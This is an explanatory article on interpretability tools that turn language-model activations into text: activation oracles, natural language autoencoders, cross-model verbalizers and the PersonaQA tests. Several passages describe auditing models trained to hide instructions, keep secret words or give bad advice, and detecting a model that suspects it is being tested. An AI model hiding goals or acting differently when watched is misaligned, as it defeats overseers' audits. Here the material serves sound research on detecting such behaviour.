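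In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for earlier interpretability methods. According to Anthropic, the right prompts revealed the instruction more often, without access to activations.

The hidden-goal test was harder. Karvonen and colleagues took six models that had learned to give bad advice in one area, such as finance or medicine, among a lot of ordinary chat. They asked each model and its original version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. An AI agent then used the oracle's answers to guess what the extra training had been about. It averaged 2 out of 5, as it did with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means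 that the agent named the area but did not notice that the advice was bad. The oracle had found "finance" in a request for a joke, which is impressive, but an auditor would mostly want to know about the bad part. (Only one of the six models behaved badly outside its area to any real extent, so a higher score may not have been possible.)

The researchers also trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with the full oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent.

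### The natural language autoencoder

All the trained verbalizers above learn from questions with known answers. This limits them to properties that researchers can plant in a prompt or look up in a dataset, which excludes what a model was planning at a line break. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained without known answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the developers can't check a description against what an activation really encodes, so they check whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

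Several people had the idea. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something similar, which they called a Consistency Lens. Chalnev independently built a closely related system, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, at about the same time as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their version in May 2026, and it is the one Anthropic has trained on its own large models.

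It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to write four or five snippets of text about a vector, with the activation in place of a special token, and generates a description. The reconstructor gets only this description. If the activation came from layer 20, the reconstructor has only the first 20 layers, because it needs to produce a layer-20 activation. A final trained map turns its state at the last token into the rebuilt activation. For the Claude models, the activation usually comes from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

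Training tries to make the rebuilt activation match the original:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average of all the activations. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the descriptions don't have to convey its original length.

A toy version with two numbers per activation shows what the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rewards. Suppose there are only four texts, and their average activation is (0.6, 0.6). The descriptions identify the tax form and the Python script reasonably well, but describe both poems simply as "a couplet about an animal":

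| Text | Activation | Rebuilt from description | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Python script | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Couplet about a rabbit | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Couplet about a mouse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The squared errors average 0.05 and the distances average 0.28, so the FVE is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.28, or 0.82. The score is high even though the descriptions are too imprecise to distinguish a rabbit from a mouse. Most of the variance is between kinds of text, such as poems, tax forms and code, so a description that gets the kind of text right accounts for most of it.

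#### The warm start

If both parts start as plain copies, training is unstable, because the verbalizer can't interpret the vector and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore start with ordinary supervised training on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Claude lists the four or five features it considers most important for predicting the next words. The verbalizer then learns to produce this list from the activation at the cut-off, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

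Claude never sees the activation, so these descriptions are guesses from the text alone. They are good enough to bring the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer also learns Claude's format of short paragraphs with topic headings from them, and keeps it through all later training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that the guesses introduce other biases too, but did not study these carefully.

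#### Reinforcement learning

After the warm start, the pair trains without Claude's guesses. The reconstructor gets a description, produces an activation, and adjusts its weights to reduce the reconstruction error. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative of this error as the reward, because its output is a series of separate words, which can't be changed slightly to see whether the error falls.

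For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. If four descriptions of one activation lead to squared errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.25, so training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last two less likely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same method to layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, using groups of eight descriptions and 500 rounds of training.

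Nothing in this reward favours readable English, and some early runs produced garbled descriptions. So the researchers subtract a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities drift away from those of the model it started as. The warm start makes the first descriptions readable and the penalty slows their decline, but the writing still gets steadily worse over training. Part of the reason may be that the reward uses the logarithm of the error. The logarithm no longer serves its original purpose, and in informal tests the descriptions were much better written without it.

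Reinforcement learning raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. The descriptions also become more useful for answering questions about the text, although some of the gains are small. On one set of classification questions, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent.

An FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, which is more than the whole J-space accounts for. An NLA could therefore, in principle, omit the J-space, a small but influential part of the activation, and still score 0.8.

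### From rabbit to mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and carry the edit back into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of Claude Opus 4.6's state at the line break of the couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout and left the rest unchanged, including the false parts.

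They then ran the reconstructor on both the original and the edited description and subtracted the first result from the second. If the reconstructor makes the same mistakes with both texts, these cancel, and what remains is mostly the effect of the edit. Finally, they added the difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Δ is the difference between the two rebuilt activations, and α sets the length of the added vector relative to h. When α was 0.5 or more, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

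But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the output was odd. One line ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another had a note in brackets after the mouse saying it was meant to be humorous. Even the successful edits spoiled the couplet, because neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". The edit also required a large change to the activation, since at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the original. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt mouse version instead had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", provided that the NLA worked at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore partly explain why the edits worked less well on Opus.

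As with other steering, a vector made from a text full of "mouse" might just push the model to say the word, whatever it was planning. Another edit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is less open to this objection. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions gave a reward for even ones, and the model almost always answered with an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at the end of that line and added the resulting vector there. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit contained no number, so it must have acted on an earlier step in how the model reached its answer. The setup is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce the original even answers through Anthropic's public interface.

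A question-answering verbalizer can also be used to turn text into a change in activations, without a reconstructor. Pan and colleagues write a question about the model's goal and the answer they want, such as "Promote veganism". They compute how to change the activation so that the verbalizer is more likely to give that answer, then use the result to adjust the target model's weights. The adjusted model suggested a mushroom burger when asked for help with a dish.

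### Asking a question or taking what comes

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, while an NLA describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation. The oracle has an advantage when someone already knows what they are looking for. For example, a secret word might account for very little of an activation's variance, so an NLA could use all 500 of its tokens to describe the text's genre and grammar without mentioning the word.

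But a question also gives the verbalizer information it can use to guess. Suppose a researcher at the couplet's line break asks an oracle whether the model is about to rhyme with "rabbit". An oracle that ignored the activation would still have an even chance of being right. A lucky guess would be much less likely if the question were "What word will the next line end with?" If an NLA mentions a rabbit when nobody has asked about rhymes or animals, that is better evidence than the same word in an oracle's answer, because it is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

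An unprompted description can reveal things that nobody would have asked about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to this. However, a description may leave out something that is in the activation, simply because other content was more useful for rebuilding it.

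The wording of a question also affects the scores. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings moved the scores by as much as 10 percent in either direction. They made these oracles by further training an NLA's verbalizer on the questions from *LatentQA*, and all of them scored higher than an oracle trained only on the questions. However, more reinforcement learning beforehand didn't reliably help, and training a model to reproduce the words before an activation often worked about as well with less compute. After two or three million examples of this simpler training, the oracles sometimes ignored the question and produced a guess at the preceding text instead.

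### The price of a description

Training an oracle takes relatively little computation. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B, because they trained small add-on matrices without changing the models' own weights. But Anthropic points out that even a short answer from an oracle takes several forward passes, which is more computation than it took to produce the activation.

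NLAs take more compute to train and to use. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100s each and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start, or more than six times what the oracle took for a model over twice the size. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so covering every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full.

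Auditors often have to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbalizer for each copy would take more resources than the audit itself. But *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned copies of the model it was trained on, with noticeably worse reconstruction only for the largest model tested. For most of the models fine-tuned to keep a word secret, the NLA's description of how their activations differed from the original model's included the secret word.

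The other way to save money is to describe only some of the tokens, but this can miss the relevant ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 random tokens from each transcript to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In one test, where the responses ran to thousands of tokens, this found fewer cases than reading what the model had written, because the model had stated its suspicion in a short passage and most of the random tokens fell outside it.

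## Whether a smaller model can describe a larger one

Most verbalizers start as copies of the target model, so a larger target needs a larger verbalizer. A small verbalizer that worked on large targets would take much less compute to train and run. In 2023, OpenAI used a larger model, GPT-4, to label the neurons of a smaller one, GPT-2, so those labels don't show that a smaller model can describe a larger one.

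The case for a small verbalizer rests on four premises: a trained map can turn the larger model's activations into inputs the smaller model can use, there is something to train the map and the verbalizer on, researchers can check the descriptions, and the smaller model has concepts and words for whatever the larger one represents. The evidence for the map is fairly good, and small verbalizers have had moderate success on short texts. Existing checks mostly cover claims about the text. Hardly anyone has tested whether a small model can describe a concept it lacks.

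### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

If two models were trained separately, the same entry in their activations has no shared meaning. The models might still arrange concepts in the same relative positions, with "rabbit" near "hare" and far from "tax form" in both. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, which holds that networks trained on large, diverse datasets tend to converge on the same representations. According to Mineault's *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the intuition is that only one geometry fits a dense enough sample of reality. In November 2026, tsogt argued in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that the hypothesis is right and that weaker models can interpret larger ones.

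The most direct evidence had appeared four days earlier. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested whether one language model can use another's activation in place of its own. They gave a model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation at "Germany" with one that a different model had computed for "France". If the first model then answers "Paris", it has used the other model's activation. Before the swap, they converted the activation with a formula that only rotates, rescales and shifts it:

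converted activation = b + s × R(h − a)

Here h is the activation, a is the average activation of the model that supplied it, and b is the average activation of the model that receives it. R is the rotation, and s is a number that sets the scale. Suppose both models have two numbers per activation, with h = (3, 1), a = (1, 1) and b = (4, 2). Subtracting a from h gives (2, 0). If R is a quarter turn anticlockwise, rotating gives (0, 2). If s is 0.5, scaling gives (0, 1), and adding b gives (4, 3). A rotation preserves angles and relative distances, so the conversion can work only if the two models arrange their activations in nearly the same shape.

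Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41 percent. It was 55 percent when the researchers inserted the receiving model's own "France" activation, and at most 2.2 percent with random or shuffled rotations. The method also worked from large models to much smaller ones:

| Activation from | Used in | Success | Success with the receiving model's own activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38% | 63% |
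| Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 65% |

The last pair goes from small to large and loses nearly as much as the first, so the difficulty isn't specific to small receivers.

Cheng and colleagues used only facts, such as capitals and authors, that both models could already recall, so their experiment can't show what happens to something that only the larger model represents. Trask (2026) therefore overstates the result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*.

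Mineault calls the hypothesis itself somewhat controversial and points to follow-up work arguing that it doesn't always hold. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves a version of it for networks that learn from pairs of observations of the same scene. Language models learn from parts of a single document instead, and LeCun argues that this is why they come to match image models only as they get larger. A text network trained on such pairs, with 109 million parameters, matched image models better than any language model he evaluated, up to 72 billion parameters. These results give only indirect reason to doubt that a small language model can describe a larger one, because two language models trained on similar web text could match each other well even if neither matched an image model.

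Larger models usually have more numbers per activation, so a linear map from a larger model's activations to a smaller model's usually loses at least one direction. For example, if a map from three numbers to two keeps only the first two, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3) both become (2, 1), and the smaller model can't tell them apart. This may not matter much for common facts. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 256 directions along which each model's activations varied most, the rotation still had a median of 74 percent of its full accuracy, but a rare concept could easily lie outside those directions.

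A map can also connect a verbalizer to a model it wasn't trained on. Neuronpedia had found that an NLA's verbalizer can sometimes label a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature when given the feature's direction in place of an activation. A June 2026 blog post, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, extends this to two models. It fitted a linear map from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-3-27B on 1,000 sentences, converted 45 Qwen features, and had Gemma's verbalizer describe them. On average, the cosine similarity between these descriptions and the Qwen verbalizer's was 0.16 higher when both described the same feature than when they described different ones. Mixing each converted feature with an average Gemma activation raised this difference to 0.21.

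This is a small experiment by a self-described non-expert, and it uses a 27B verbalizer to describe a 7B model, which is the less useful direction. A rotation scored significantly lower than a more flexible linear map, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that flexible maps rarely did better. Still, the experiment is some evidence that a fairly simple map preserves enough information for a description.

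### The Universal Activation Verbalizer

In the most direct test of small verbalizers, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (May 2026), researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and elsewhere trained Qwen models of several sizes to answer questions about the activations of other models.

An adapter connects the two models by converting one activation into a series of soft tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format as word embeddings but don't correspond to any word. The adapter first expands the activation into eight lists, then uses attention to build the soft tokens from them. The verbalizer receives the soft tokens followed by a question in ordinary text.

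If an activation is too wide for one soft token, an adapter can spread it over many. In one version of the adapter, a single activation of 4,096 numbers from Llama 3.1 8B becomes 64 soft tokens of 2,560 numbers each, or 163,840 numbers in all. But the default adapter for a 4B verbalizer has 241 million parameters, and each layer of each target model needs its own.

In the first of two training stages, the researchers freeze the verbalizer and train only the adapter, on 469,000 texts. The verbalizer has to reproduce the text up to the point where the activation was taken, so the adapter learns to produce soft tokens that the verbalizer can use. In the second stage, they use about 950,000 questions and answers to train the adapter together with small matrices added to the verbalizer. Some questions are about details, such as a person's profession, and others are about the gist. No text is longer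 than 64 tokens.

Researchers therefore have plenty of training data and can easily make more. But Qwen3-14B wrote the questions and answers from the texts, without access to the target's activations, so the training does not reward a verbalizer for reporting something the target itself computed.

The researchers then tested verbalizers of four sizes on activations from layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the answers with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by similarity of meaning, so a paraphrase can still score well:

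| Verbalizer | Validation loss (lower is better) | BERTScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.388 |

Only the 0.6B and 4B verbalizers are smaller than the target. The 4B model did almost as well as Llama reading its own activations, which scored 0.379, and a gap of 0.010 is at the edge of statistical significance. Most of the loss was on factual details, where it scored 0.402 to Llama's 0.421. On summaries it was level. Even the 0.6B verbalizer was far ahead of the untrained methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, which scored about −0.14 on the same target. (The paper's discussion describes the 8B verbalizer's answers as worse than the 4B's on every measure. In its own figures they are worse only on BERTScore, by 0.001, and better on the other three.)

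Part of these scores comes from guessing. When the researchers removed the soft tokens, the trained verbalizer still did much better than an untrained one on questions about features such as tone and topic, because it had learned what such answers usually look like. Without the tokens, it was much weaker on facts and summaries, so those answers did depend on the activation. It is unclear how much of the 0.6B verbalizer's score comes from guessing. Someone has also posted a verbalizer of that size on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but one person's model card is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

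Larger targets were no harder for the verbalizer to read. The same 4B verbalizer scored 0.344 on its own activations, 0.354 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.377 on Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size. It is odd that it scored highest on the largest target and lowest on its own model. A possible reason is that the questions are all about the text, and a larger model's longer activation vectors may preserve more of it. If so, the result gives little reason to expect that a small verbalizer could report a larger model's more sophisticated inferences.

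Using a smaller verbalizer saves a moderate amount of compute. Training a 12B model to read its own activations took 7.1 GPU-hours for one pass through the data in the first stage and 26.5 in the second. A 4B verbalizer took 2.7 and 11.6 GPU-hours, less than half as much in total, and its validation loss was slightly higher, at 1.659 compared with 1.600. The researchers can also record the target's activations in advance and then remove the target from memory.

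They also tried keeping the add-on matrices from one target and training only a new adapter for the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the 4B verbalizer's BERTScore from 0.369 to 0.346, a drop that an organisation with many models to examine might well accept.

The answers are not very good in absolute terms. Two language models judged samples of 50 answers per task against the original texts. For factual questions, they rated 64 to 70 percent of the answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24 to 30 percent at least partly right about the details. For summaries, the figures were 8 to 16 percent for the topic and 4 to 6 percent for the details. These scores match those of the 4B verbalizer reading its own model, so a mismatch between models can't be the main cause of the low scores.

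In one failure, the text was about Syria moving its security forces out of several places in Lebanon. The verbalizer described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees. The country and the security forces are right, but the verbalizer made up the rest. The researchers warn that a fluent description isn't necessarily faithful to the activation, and that their method reads out what an activation represents and should not be taken as a causal or mechanistic explanation.

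### Explaining what a model does with an activation

A verbalizer can correctly report the topic of a text even if it has no information about how the target model will use that topic. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe what individual features respond to and to predict the effects of changing an activation. Researchers can check both the descriptions and the predictions against measurements of the target.

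The privileged access hypothesis holds that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. If this is right, it counts against using verbalizers smaller than the model they describe, because they are always different models.

Their main target was Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer received the direction of one SAE feature in place of a word and learned to produce the feature's existing label. Explainers that needed one also had a linear map for the target's directions, trained at the same time. The researchers then tested the explainers on new features and on full activations, which had not been part of the training. They scored the descriptions much as OpenAI had scored its neuron labels, by the correlation between predicted and real activations, here multiplied by 100:

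| Explainer | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a random initial map | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with an aligned initial map | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| No explainer, label copied from the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 |

At first sight, this strongly supports privileged access. With a random initial map, the 70B model did worse than the 8B target despite having almost nine times as many parameters. On full activations, both the 70B model and Qwen3-8B did worse than copying a label.

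But the random map caused much of the 70B model's poor result. In another run, Li and colleagues first fitted the map to turn the target's activations into those the 70B model computes for the same text. This raised the 70B model's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, and its score on features matched the target's. The remaining gap on full activations might reflect privileged access, or a linear map may be inadequate. Llama-3-8B also did about as well as the target, so an explainer evidently doesn't have to be the same model as the target if it is similar enough.

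This helps explain why *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports a much smaller penalty for using a different model. Its adapters are larger than a linear map, and their first training stage uses hundreds of thousands of full activations, whereas Li and colleagues trained their explainers only on features. The tasks also differ, since *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests whether an explainer can recover what a text was about, while Li and colleagues test whether it can predict where else a direction will be active.

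A model also needs fewer examples to learn to explain itself than another model needs to learn to explain it, which matters because labels are expensive. With 1,024 training features per layer, less than one percent of those available, Llama reached 71 percent of its final score on new features. Qwen reached 35 percent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

In the patching experiment, an explainer model received a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", the layers and position to be changed, and an activation taken from a similar prompt about Rome. It had to predict whether the target model's answer would change and what the new answer would be. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, Llama was exactly right 48.6 percent of the time and Qwen3-8B 41.7 percent. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen was right 64.0 percent of the time and Llama 54.1 percent.

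When the researchers trained the self-explainers without the inserted activation, accuracy fell only to 45.2 percent for Llama and 59.9 percent for Qwen. Each model still predicted itself better without the activation than the other model did with it, so much of the advantage probably comes from the explainer's ability to anticipate its own answers rather than from reading the activation. A better adapter can't give a small verbalizer that ability. Even if the verbalizer could read a large model's state perfectly, it might not be able to work out what the remaining layers would do with it.

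A third experiment shows that general ability can outweigh any privileged access. The explainers had to predict whether removing a hint from the prompt would change a model's multiple-choice answer, and what the new answer would be. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was exactly right about itself 18.2 percent of the time, while Qwen3-8B was right about Llama 33.1 percent of the time. This result supports using a different model as the explainer, but not a smaller one, which will usually be less capable.

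Li and colleagues did not test any explainer smaller than its target, so their results are only indirect evidence about small verbalizers. The obvious missing experiment would use a small relative of the target as the explainer, with an aligned map. There is some reason to expect such an explainer to do well, because in the swaps by Cheng and colleagues, activations from Llama 3.1 8B worked in Llama 3.2 3B nearly as often as the 3B model's own.

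### A concept the smaller model lacks

A small language model has probably learned all the concepts involved in news stories, biographies and capital cities. A target would be harder to describe if it used a concept the verbalizer has never learned.

Zugzwang is a chess term for a position in which a player has to move but every move makes things worse. Suppose a large model is reading about a negotiation where the side that makes the next offer will lose. Its activation represents the situation as zugzwang, though the word isn't in the text, and the small verbalizer has neither the word nor the concept.

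A verbalizer may not need a word for a concept to describe it. tsogt compares interpretation to Person Do Thing, a party game in which players describe a secret using only 33 words. They usually succeed, at least with simple secrets like chocolate or salt. Similarly, "someone has to act, and anything they do will hurt them" conveys zugzwang without any chess terms. But the players already know what they are describing, whereas the verbalizer would have to describe a concept it had never understood.

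A small model may be able to describe an idea it has no single concept for if the map carries over the idea's parts. Here, the target's activation may also represent that someone is obliged to act and that all the options are harmful. If the small model has concepts for those parts, it can combine them in a sentence. If the target has only a single direction for the whole idea, a simple map will put that direction somewhere among the small model's own concepts. Suppose it arrives as (0.9, 0.4) in a model with two numbers per activation, where "stalemate" is (1, 0) and "obligation" is (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.91 with "stalemate" and 0.41 with "obligation", so the small model will probably write "stalemate".

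Describing the target's prediction as a "stalemate" would be a bad mistake because it looks so reasonable. In a chess stalemate, the player to move has no legal move and the game is a draw. A reader would conclude that the target predicts the negotiation will end evenly, when it predicts that whichever side acts next will lose.

A trained adapter could avoid this by turning the one direction into several soft tokens that together form a definition. It would have to learn this from examples, with answers written by a person or model that understood zugzwang. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used answers written by Qwen3-14B. If the target model were more capable than any available teacher, nobody could write the answers.

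An NLA doesn't need a teacher. If "stalemate" led to a worse reconstruction than a longer description of the idea, training would favour the longer description. But the difference in reconstruction might be too small to have much effect, just as an NLA can score well without distinguishing a rabbit from a mouse.

The errors found so far suggest that a verbalizer will often name a concept close to the right one. The Universal Activation Verbalizer sometimes confuses similar entities. Its 4B version, reading its own model, scored much higher on Wikipedia texts about people (BERTScore 0.475) than on texts about abstract concepts (0.313). In the experiment with Qwen and Gemma features, the verbalizer described a feature for food and recipes as being about cooking mushrooms. Gemma-3-27B has a concept of food, so the fault must lie in the conversion or in the verbalizer's handling of it. Someone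 with only the description couldn't tell such a fault from a missing concept.

A small model may also have more concepts than it appears to. Cheng and colleagues studied "dark memories", facts that a model stores but fails to recall. When they inserted a converted activation from another model, the model recalled 18 percent of these facts. A small verbalizer might similarly be able to describe some things from a large model's activations that it couldn't explain if asked. This can't help with a concept that is absent from its weights.

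An invented concept would make a cleaner test than zugzwang, because researchers could be sure that the small model had never seen it. They could train a large model on documents about the concept, exclude it from the training data of the verbalizer and adapter, and then ask open questions whose answers would differ for the most similar familiar concept. For zugzwang, one such question is what happens to the side that acts next. The invented biographies that Karvonen and colleagues used come fairly close to this design, but their verbalizers were the same size as the target models.

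## Whether the text draws on the target or on the verbalizer

Suppose a target language model reads about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and a verbalizer that gets only the target's activations answers that the country's currency is the New Zealand dollar. The answer is right, but it may not be evidence about the target. The target may have represented the dollar while reading, or the verbalizer may have recovered the words "New Zealand" from the activations and supplied the dollar from its own knowledge.

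Privileged information comes from a model's internals, and nobody could get it from the model's input and output alone. Since the weights and the prompt determine the model's internal state, this information must be something the target's weights added to the prompt. The verbalizer can also answer correctly without it, either through text inversion, where it recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text, or from its own knowledge, since it is a language model too.

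Text inversion makes a description redundant for anyone who already has the text, as auditors usually do. It doesn't make the description false, because the activation does contain the text. The verbalizer's own knowledge is a more serious problem, because it can lead to false claims about what the target knows.

### Scoring well without activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources. (This is Millicent Li, not the Li whose group trained models to explain their own computations.) They began with six tasks that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. They used Llama 3.1 8B as both the target and the verbalizer, and tested Patchscopes, which needs no training, and the trained verbalizer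 from *LatentQA*.

Their first control was an ordinary copy of Llama that got the input text and the question but no activations. For a second experiment, they trained another copy to rebuild the input text from the activations at layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the rebuilt text. They also rebuilt text from a single activation, using a small model called T5. These are the averages over the six tasks:

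| What the answer is based on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Activations at every position, read by the *LatentQA* verbalizer | 64% |
| The input text, with no activations | 64% |
| Text rebuilt from the activations at every position | 64% |
| One activation, read by Patchscopes | 38% |
| Text rebuilt from one activation | 31% |

With Ministral 8B in place of Llama, the text-only control beat the trained verbalizer by 68 percent to 61.

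The text-only control shows that these tasks don't require privileged information, so a good score on them isn't evidence that a verbalizer conveys any. It doesn't show that the verbalizers ignore the activations, which are their only source for the text. The second experiment settled whether the activations contain enough of the text to answer from, by rebuilding the text from them. With activations from every position, the rebuilt text matched the original nearly word for word. A single activation preserved the general sense but lost the names, so "Pizza Hut Park" became "the Emirates Stadium". The two experiments show that the verbalizers could have got these scores by recovering the text from the activations, but don't prove that they did so.

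The three averages are equal, but scores on individual tasks differ. The trained verbalizer did 8 points better than the rebuilt text on both tasks about athletes and 14 points worse on matching foods to countries. The Patchscopes average is also uncertain. It rose from 38 to 49 percent when Li and colleagues ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel.

Text inversion is a good method if the only goal is to learn what a target has read. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use it deliberately in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They train a model to rebuild the text from one activation, and a separate model answers questions from the result. At first this did worse than the trained verbalizers. The researchers then sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained the model to prefer those that kept the gist, the details and the names. After four rounds, a Qwen3-4B model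 reading activations from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.62 on questions about the text. An activation oracle scored 0.42 and the *LatentQA* verbalizer 0.48, although both were copies of Llama.

The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the model that graded the answers had also supplied the training rewards. More than a third of the final reconstructions were highly repetitive. Still, when a verbalizer does well on questions about the input, it has not yet done anything that a good text inverter can't do.

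### When the verbalizer comes from another family

Using a verbalizer from a different model family makes the experiment cleaner, because the verbalizer shares no weights with the target. Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B on Llama's activations the same way they had trained Llama. Ministral averaged about 8 percent on the six tasks, compared with 64 percent for Llama reading its own activations. For example, after Llama processed a text about paella in the Balearic Islands, Ministral gave the dish's country of origin as Japan.

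Ministral did adequately on questions like those in its training data, so it had learned something from Llama's activations, but this didn't carry over to new tasks. Li and colleagues accept that their training may have been inadequate. They did not use a dedicated adapter between the two models, and the Universal Activation Verbalizer, which has one, lost much less. They also ask which verbalizer we should believe if this approach does work and two verbalizers describe the same activation differently.

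A verbalizer can also take its answer from the wording of the question. The *LatentQA* verbalizer was given activations from a text about the New Zealand coin, along with a prompt asserting that the official currency must be the shekel, and it answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel".

### PersonaQA

To rule out the text and the verbalizer as sources, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had been trained on. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport, and trained the target on about 500 biographies and interviews per person. The target then read only "My name is" and a person's name. The verbalizer, which had not been trained on the biographies, had to complete phrases such as "The favorite food of".

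The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the plausible version, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version deals the same facts out at random, and he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up: Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the average scores over the six attributes were:

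| Version the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | *LatentQA* verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the plausible version, the *LatentQA* verbalizer scored twice as high as the text-only control, which by itself would suggest that it was reading something from the target. Its score fell sharply on the shuffled version, which removes the clue in the name. When Li and colleagues graded its answers about the shuffled target against the plausible facts, which that target had never learned, it scored 40 percent overall and 94 percent on countries. It was evidently recovering the name and inferring a likely country from it.

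The 12 percent for Patchscopes comes mostly from sports and board games, where there are few likely answers. Patchscopes also gets many attempts at each question, one for each layer where the researchers insert the activation. An ordinary Llama given the same number of attempts but no activations got 19 percent on both sports and board games, not far below the 24 and 27 percent for Patchscopes.

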